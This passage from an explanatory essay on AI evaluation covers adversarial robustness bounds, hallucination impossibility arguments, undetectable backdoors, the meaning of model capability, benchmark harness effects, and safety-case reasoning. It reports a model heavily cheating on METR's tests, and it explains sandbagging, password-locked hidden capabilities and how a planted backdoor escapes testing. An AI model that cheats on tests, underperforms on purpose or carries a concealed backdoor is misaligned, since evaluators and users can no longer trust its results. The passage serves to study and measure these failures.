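Photographs don't look like random noise, so the bound doesn't apply to them directly. A tester can satisfy its assumption by adding random noise to copies of one photograph. If the classifier misclassifies 1 percent of the noisy copies, at least half of the copies lie within 2.33σ of an image it misclassifies. This doesn't prove that the original photograph is that close to an error.

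*Adversarial Spheres* (2018) proved a similar result for a made-up task. Each input is a point on one of two spheres with the same centre, and the classifier has to tell which sphere it is on. The radii are 1 and 1.3, according to *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019), and both spheres are equally likely. In 500 dimensions, if any classifier gets 1 percent of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about 0.10. Two random points on the same sphere are about 1.41 apart.

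The result holds only for a model that makes some errors. A rule that separates the two spheres by whether a point is more than 1.15 from the centre classifies every point on them correctly, and moving a point by less than 0.15 cannot change its classification. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that produces a robust classifier for this task, but says that standard network designs are extremely hard to make robust on it in high dimensions. A robust solution can therefore exist even where the usual training rarely finds it.

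*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves that if a class of images is spread out enough, nearly every member is either misclassified or close to a point that the classifier puts in another class. The proof applies to inputs on a sphere or in a cube, such as the set of all images with colour values from 0 to 1, and does not require knowing the classifier's error rate.

"Spread out enough" is the difficult condition. Let V be the class's highest density divided by the density of a uniform distribution, and let m be the share of the cube that is safely far from any border. The chance that a random member of the class is safe is at most V·m. In many dimensions m can be extremely small, but V may be extremely large. If all cat photographs fit into 10^-1000 of the cube's volume, V is at least 10^1000, and the bound is trivial unless m is below 10^-1000.

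A textbook chapter in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the sphere bound "a warning about geometry, not a proof that real-image robustness is impossible", which seems right. The bounds explain why a very low error rate gives so little protection against an attacker who can make small changes. But they apply even less well to prompts than to photographs, because they depend on a meaningful measure of distance between inputs.

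### A correct answer chosen to differ from the model's

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, claim that no language model can avoid hallucination. The word usually means stating something false as if it were true, but they define it formally, using a function f that assigns one correct reply to every prompt. A model hallucinates if its reply differs from f's on at least one prompt.

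Their proof uses a diagonal argument, a method that Georg Cantor invented in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Take three models and three yes-or-no questions:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model B | no | **no** | yes |
| Model C | yes | yes | **no** |
| "Correct" answer | no | yes | yes |

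The bottom row reverses each bold answer on the diagonal, so model A is wrong on question 1, B on question 2 and C on question 3. The same procedure works for an endless list of models and an endless list of prompts, as long as a computer could produce both lists. Xu and colleagues also extend it so that every model is wrong on infinitely many prompts. They define the correct reply to each prompt so that it differs from the replies of all the models up to the same position in the list of models.

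The proof's weakness is that its correct answers depend on the models. For any single model, it in effect defines "correct" as an answer other than the model's. But the pharmacy's maximum for a 44-pound child is the same whatever the assistant answers, and a short program that multiplies weight by 15 gets the maximum right for every child. The order of the quantifiers matters here, as it does in distinguishing one attack for every question from an attack for each question. Every model errs on some task, but it doesn't follow that every model errs on the pharmacy's task.

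Xu and colleagues have a better argument for some fixed tasks. A list of every n-letter string from a two-letter alphabet has 2^n entries, which is over a million for n = 20. A model whose computing time grows only as a fixed power of the prompt's length must fail to produce the full list when n is large enough. This is a real limit, but it shows little about questions with short answers.

They also note that a model that refuses to answer never hallucinates in their sense, and that the theorem doesn't apply to a system that can look up information about f, such as an assistant with access to the dosing table.

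### Infinitely many failures can be rare

A diagonal argument doesn't give a failure rate, because it doesn't specify how likely each prompt is. Suppose prompts are numbered from 1 and prompt i turns up with probability (1/2)^i. A model that fails on every prompt after the thirtieth fails on infinitely many prompts, but customers would send one of them only about once in a billion queries. If X contains only prompts of up to 1,000 tokens, the guaranteed failures might all be too long to be in X.

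*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the diagonal argument and concludes that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". That doesn't follow, because the argument doesn't show how common failing inputs are.

The main reply comes from Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They accept that for some choice of correct answers, every model fails on infinitely many inputs. But they prove that for any choice of correct answers and any distribution of prompts, enough training data can make the probability of a hallucination as small as desired, provided the data is correct and comes from the same distribution as the prompts in use.

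The proof uses a deliberately simple program that memorises every prompt and reply in its training data and returns an empty reply to anything else. With enough data, the program will have memorised nearly every prompt that is likely to turn up. But the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the length of the prompts. There are far too many possible prompts of even ten tokens to memorise, so nobody could train an assistant this way.

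The reply therefore shows that the diagonal argument can't explain why real models hallucinate as often as they do, but it doesn't show that their hallucinations are rare. Suzuki and colleagues attribute practical failures to the training data or the algorithm, including limits on computing time. How often the pharmacy's assistant is wrong still has to be measured.

### Failing inputs that no tester can find

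A failing input may exist and still be practically impossible to find. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets it get any application approved by adjusting a few details, such as the last digits of the requested amount.

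One version uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The company changes the program to check the details of each application for a valid signature. If there is one, the program returns the answer the company wants, and otherwise it decides as it would have without the backdoor. A tester who sees only inputs and outputs would have to forge a signature to find a single application that exposes the difference. If each guess had a 1 in 2^128 chance of success, a billion guesses a second would take about 10^22 years.

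Every application then has a failing neighbour, but no feasible test will find one. A search that finds no failures is equally likely with and without the backdoor, so it doesn't change the odds of a backdoor. A random sample doesn't help either, since ordinary applicants practically never submit a valid signature. For the same reason, the backdoor hardly changes the failure rate in ordinary use, but it matters when the threat model includes someone with the key.

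A tester who can read the program might notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to hide a backdoor even from such a tester in two simple kinds of classifier, including a ReLU network with one hidden layer. The company runs the normal training method on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses. No efficient procedure can then tell the backdoored classifier from one trained without tampering, even with all the parameters and the training data.

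These proofs assume that certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution. Cryptographers rely on similar assumptions, but nobody has proved them. The stronger construction also covers only those simple classifiers, so it doesn't show that anyone could hide, or has hidden, a backdoor this well in a large language model.

The result also limits verification. Suppose a training method always produces robust classifiers, and someone can plant an undetectable backdoor in them. A sound verifier cannot certify a backdoored copy as robust, because it isn't. If the verifier could quickly certify the originals, anyone could use it to distinguish them from the backdoored copies, which the theorem rules out. So no fast, sound verifier can certify the originals.

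### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Since searching is hopeless in these cases, Goldwasser and colleagues consider ways to disable a backdoor that nobody has located. One is to make the company prove it ran the training correctly, using random numbers it didn't choose alone. This takes considerably more computing than ordinary training. It also works only if the bank knows which training method it wants, but many customers pay the company for that expertise.

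The bank could instead train the program a little further itself to try to disrupt the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that backdoors based on signatures can survive such training. They leave open whether backdoors hidden in the random numbers can also be made to survive it.

Their third option is to add random noise to each input before classifying it, much as in randomized smoothing. The smoothing guarantee holds for any classifier, including one with a backdoor. If the smoothed answer for an input is correct, a backdoor that relies on changes smaller than the certified radius won't work on that input, even if nobody has found the backdoor. But a company that knows how much noise to expect can plant a backdoor that uses larger changes, and adding enough noise to stop those may make the classifier useless on ordinary inputs.

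The pharmacy can block overdoses with a program that compares each dose with the table. This works whatever prompt produced the overdose, even if that prompt was impossible to find in advance. The bank can't check its classifier this way because it has no table of correct decisions, which is why it wanted a classifier.

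## Claims that a model can or cannot do a task

After the overdose for the 44-pound child, the pharmacy's manager says the assistant can't convert pounds to kilograms. The tester disagrees, because the assistant gets the dose right when she adds "convert the weight to kilograms first" to the same question. Both are generalizing from one result, and they also disagree about how much help the assistant may get.

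### Two quantifiers in "can"

"The assistant can convert pounds to kilograms" usually means something like this:

There is a set-up w in W with which the assistant succeeds on most inputs x in X.

X is a set of tasks of one kind, such as converting any weight from 10 to 200 pounds. A *set-up* is everything the assistant gets besides the task, including instructions, worked examples, tools such as a calculator, and any further training. W is the set of set-ups the speaker allows.

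Saying that a model "can" do a task therefore means that, with some set-up in W, it succeeds on most inputs. People rarely state the limits of W, but without limits the claim is nearly empty. If W includes every prompt, one of them contains a complete conversion table. If W includes unlimited further training, almost any model "can" do almost anything that training could teach it.

Some tasks have only one input. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) claims that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks of points and lines. If the proof is correct, Sol can prove the conjecture, no matter how many of its other attempts failed. Addition has many inputs, and a model can get one sum right by luck or from memory. To be able to add, it must also get sums right that nobody has tried.

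### What one failing input proves

The original overdose bears on each version of the manager's claim differently.

| Claim | What the overdose proves about it |
|---|---|
| With its current instructions, the assistant converts every weight correctly | it is false |
| With its current instructions, it converts most weights correctly | very little |
| With some permitted set-up, it converts most weights correctly | nothing about set-ups nobody tried |
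| No permitted set-up gets it to convert most weights correctly | nothing about set-ups nobody tried |

"Very little" in the second row applies when the tester was looking for failures, since any imperfect assistant has some. A failure on a single random question would be stronger evidence, because an assistant that is right half the time is ten times as likely to fail it as one that is right 95 percent of the time. But four correct answers to further random questions would outweigh that failure.

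The failure may also come from chance variation in the reply, ambiguous wording or an error in reading the answer, rather than from converting weights. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists these possible causes and recommends judging a capability by consistent results on groups of similar tasks.

Saying that a model cannot do a task means that it would fail with every possible set-up. If a tester tries 30 set-ups and none works, someone else's set-up might still work. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) similarly warns that it is particularly hard to show that a system lacks a capability, because results depend so much on the examples chosen and on how people ask.

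### The same games with two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. A model plays through a *harness*, software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and determines what it can remember between moves.

On the leaderboard for one of these games, no leading model had got past the first level. OpenAI then ran GPT-5.6 Sol with a harness that kept the model's reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations, and the model solved all six levels. It would have been wrong to conclude from the leaderboard that current models couldn't solve this game.

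ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, later tested GPT-6 Astra with two of its own harnesses, each at six levels of reasoning effort. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
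|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, come from different effort levels, but the gap at any one level is just as striking. The Provider Adapter also achieved its higher scores for less money. At maximum effort, its run cost $17,332, while the Standard run cost $26,098. More effort didn't always help. With the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with low effort, so a tester can't assume that the highest settings are the best.

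If W includes the Provider Adapter, 99.9 percent is the relevant score for judging whether Astra can solve these games. The 62.7 percent score then shows only that one permitted set-up works less well. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions.

Many people confused these two purposes. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a comparison between Astra's 99.9 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the like-for-like comparison is with Astra's 62.7 percent on that harness. That is still a large improvement, but some of the gap in the widely shared comparison came from the change of harness.

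Neither score shows what Astra can do outside such games. ARC Prize points out that these games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

### Success in any try or in every try

The number of tries is also part of the set-up. If a model succeeds on a task with probability p in each independent try, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k, as with repeated attacks. The chance of success in all k tries is p^k.

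The two move apart quickly. With p = 0.7:

| Tries | At least one success | Success in every try |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 91% | 49% |
| 4 | 99.2% | 24% |
| 8 | 99.99% | 5.8% |

The same model can look nearly perfect or nearly useless on eight tries, depending on whether we measure how often at least one try succeeds or how often all eight do. The first measure suits a mathematician who can check eight attempts at a proof and keep one that works, but a pharmacy whose assistant answers eight parents needs all eight answers to be right.

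OpenAI reported one of Astra's results in the more flattering form. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a compiled program does, Astra scored 99.2 percent "within four attempts", as Willison noted at the launch. Its success rate on a single attempt might be much lower. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a single-attempt rate of 70 percent would produce that score. If Astra always solved some tasks and never solved the others, its single-attempt rate would be the full 99.2 percent. Between these two cases, the share of tasks it would solve in all four attempts could be anywhere from about 24 to 99.2 percent.

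Whether a model "can" do a task also depends on the success rate required. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two thresholds. A model can solve a task if its success rate is above the upper threshold, which is meant to exclude lucky guesses, and cannot if the rate is practically zero. Tasks in between belong to neither group. A model that succeeds 70 percent of the time can do the task if the upper threshold is 50 percent, but if the threshold is 90 percent, the task belongs to neither group. People who disagree about whether a model can do something may therefore agree on its success rate but be using different thresholds.

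### Whether the model was trying

A model may fail a test because it refused or did something other than the task. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin proposed a definition of capability that excludes such cases. As *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises it, a system has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried".

More exactly, a model can do a task if there is some set-up in which, across the task's inputs, its output reliably succeeds when that output is best explained as directed at the task. "Trying" is shorthand for that explanation, and Harding and Sharadin don't claim that models have intentions. Their suggested behavioural test for trying is whether the output changes when the tester changes something that matters to the task and stays the same when she changes something that doesn't.

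Suppose a customer types "whatever I ask, answer 300 milligrams" and then asks about the 44-pound child. The assistant answers 300 milligrams, which is correct. But if a tester changes the weight to 33 pounds, the assistant still answers 300 milligrams, although the maximum is now about 225. The assistant was only following the instruction, so its correct answer is no evidence that it can work out doses.

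Refusals are excluded in the same way. If the assistant declines 60 of 100 dosing questions and gets 38 of the other 40 right, it succeeds on 38 percent of all questions but on 95 percent of those it tried. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that many evaluations mix up what a model can do with what it is inclined to do or refuses to do. The 95 percent may overstate what the assistant can do, though, because it may have declined the hardest questions. And if it had tried only three questions and got them all right, its true success rate on such questions could still be as low as 29 percent.

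A well-known objection concerns a model that never tries. Safety training might work so well that no prompt could get a model to write hate speech. "If it tried, it would succeed" might still be true of that model, yet most people would say that the training had removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge the problem and suggest a further condition, that some action leading to success must be practically available to the model. They measure availability by how probable the action is, so the definition again depends on an elicitation probability and on someone's choice of how low is too low.

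Another difficulty is that the tester can get conflicting results when she checks whether the pharmacy assistant's 660-milligram answer was an attempt to work out the dose. When she changes the weight to 33 pounds, the answer drops to 495 milligrams, which suggests that it was an attempt. But when she changes "pounds" to "kilograms", the answer stays at 660, although the correct maximum has risen from 300 to 660. The assistant ignored a change that matters, so by that test it wasn't attempting the task. If she discards the result for that reason, she discards the evidence that the assistant can't handle pounds. Harding and Sharadin recommend fixing the test in advance, which stops her from choosing the more convenient version afterwards, but she still has to decide which changes to include.

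### When a model cheats

What counts as an attempt can change a result greatly. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's *50% time horizon*, which is the length of task that the model completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic harness.

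METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, Sol's time horizon under this rule was about 11.3 hours, similar to the older Claude Opus 4.6's. Counting the cheating runs as successes raised it to over 270 hours, far longer than the tasks in the test, which take people a day at most.

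METR also calculated an estimate without the cheating runs, which roughly follows Harding and Sharadin's definition if cheating isn't an attempt at the task. R&D World reported that this estimate was 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Excluding the runs removed the data from some of the most informative tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

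Counting cheating as failure makes sense for someone who wants to use the model as a programmer, because a program that only appears to work is useless. But a run in which the model cheated doesn't show that it would have failed if it had followed the rules. Finding a loophole in a test also shows some skill, though perhaps not the one METR wanted to measure. The 11.3 hours is therefore a poor upper limit on what Sol can do.

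### Measuring how far a capability goes

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, propose a rival account that replaces a single yes or no with a measure of how a model's chance of success changes as the task gets more demanding. They compare a capability to the fragility of a glass, which an engineer measures by finding out how hard a blow the glass can take.

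For arithmetic, Voudouris and colleagues suggest varying the number of steps, the number of digits, and how complicated the carrying is. The tester has to define these features before she sees any results. Otherwise "hard" would just mean whatever the model gets wrong. She holds the model fixed, varies the features and estimates

p(success | features of the task, properties of the model).

Suppose a model adds two-digit numbers correctly 99 percent of the time, four-digit numbers 95 percent of the time and eight-digit numbers 60 percent of the time. An average of 85 percent hides this pattern and would change if the tester added more two-digit sums. The pattern also gives her reason to expect accuracy between 60 and 95 percent on six-digit numbers, which she hasn't tried. Voudouris and colleagues compare reporting an average to dipping eight makeshift indicators, including a piece of chocolate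 and two people's hands, into a cup of tea, getting five positive reactions and reporting that the tea has a temperature of 62.5 percent.

This approach describes gradual decline much better than the word "can" does. Its weakness is that extending results to untested inputs depends on having found the features that make the task hard. Voudouris and colleagues admit that nobody has a mature theory of what those features are for language models. For the River Crossing puzzles in "The Illusion of Thinking", even the number of pairs was a poor guide to difficulty.

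### Capabilities that a model hides

In the cases so far, the testers were at worst unlucky or careless. A model could also be trained to look less capable than it is, or could do badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

A *password-locked* model shows how this could work. Suppose a developer trains the assistant to convert pounds correctly if the prompt contains a particular string of 30 random characters, and otherwise to treat pounds as kilograms. In ordinary tests it behaves the same as an assistant that never learned to convert. The claim "the assistant can convert pounds" is true if W includes every prompt, but practically nobody could show it by searching for a prompt that works, as with a backdoor that needs a secret key.

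The tester can get around this with further training, which doesn't require the password. She trains a copy of the assistant on, say, 50 correctly answered questions about paracetamol, with no password in them, and then tests the copy on questions about other medicines. If its success rate jumps from 5 to 90 percent, the assistant probably had the skill already, though the 50 examples might have taught it to the copy. To find out, she can give the same training to a similar model known to lack the skill. If that model only reaches 20 percent, teaching can't easily explain the copy's jump to 90.

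Harding and Sharadin treat the retrained copy as a different model, so its success doesn't strictly prove that the original had the ability. But they count it as indirect evidence if the retraining was very small compared with the original training, and they suggest measuring how hard a capability is to bring out by how much retraining it takes. They give safety training as a real example of a hidden capability. Models trained to refuse harmful requests mostly keep the ability to fulfil them, and further training can easily bring it out again, even when nobody intends it to.

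If the copy doesn't improve, the tester has again found no hidden skill, but she may have used too few examples or the wrong ones. She could check her training with another positive control, by hiding a skill in several models herself and counting how many recover it. The detection rates from AuditBench can't replace this control, because a hidden skill may be easier or harder to uncover than the behaviours planted there.

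### Arguing that a model is too weak to be dangerous

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. One kind, an *inability argument*, claims that the model couldn't cause a certain harm even if somebody wanted it to. For an attack on a computer network, it might run as follows:

1. To carry out the attack with the model's help, a person would need the model to do task T.
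2. A model that can do T can also do an easier test task, P.
3. With the best set-up the evaluators could find, the model failed at P.
4. Attackers won't find a much better set-up.

If all four are true, the model can't do T for those attackers. Reaching this conclusion doesn't require testing T itself, which may be illegal or too dangerous. Voudouris and colleagues compare this to how engineers estimate a material's strength without testing it to failure. They think the hard part is finding a measure of difficulty that applies to both the harmless tasks and the dangerous ones.

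The argument fails if any of its steps is wrong. An attacker may need the model for only part of T and do the rest by hand, or the model may fail at P for a reason unrelated to T, such as a required answer format. The model may also refuse to do P, or sandbag by failing on purpose. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it access to a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer safeguards, and to the model's unedited reasoning. Such access makes it easier to tell inability from refusal, and the reasoning might reveal sandbagging.

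Step 4 is usually the weakest because it is a universal claim about what other people will find. If a better harness can raise a score from 62.7 to 98.6 percent at the same reasoning effort, evaluators need a good reason to believe that no similar improvement will follow. Claims about models available only through a company's website are easier to support, since the company controls most of the set-up. If the model's parameters are public or somebody steals them, W also includes further training.

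Low scores on long tasks can be especially misleading. Suppose an attack has ten steps and the model gets each one right 70 percent of the time. In a test that requires all ten in a row, it succeeds 2.8 percent of the time and so appears unable to carry out the attack. But an attacker who can tell whether each step worked, and can try each one up to eight times, has a 99.9 percent chance of completing all ten if the tries are independent. Evaluators who rely on the 2.8 percent therefore have to show that attackers can't check or repeat the steps, for instance because a failed step would trigger an alarm.

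Published evaluations contain arguments of this kind, though usually less formal ones. METR evaluated the risk that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could automate AI research, or copy itself and keep running outside anyone's control, and judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessors. It based this judgment partly on a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350, and partly on the absence of major changes in how OpenAI had built and trained the model.

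The same reasoning would be much harder to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol. Even its lowest estimate, 11.3 hours, is nearly twice the top of that range. The higher estimates depend on runs in which the model cheated, so the evaluators can't say how far above 11.3 hours the true figure might be. To argue that a model can't do a task, evaluators need an upper limit on what it can do, and this test didn't provide one.
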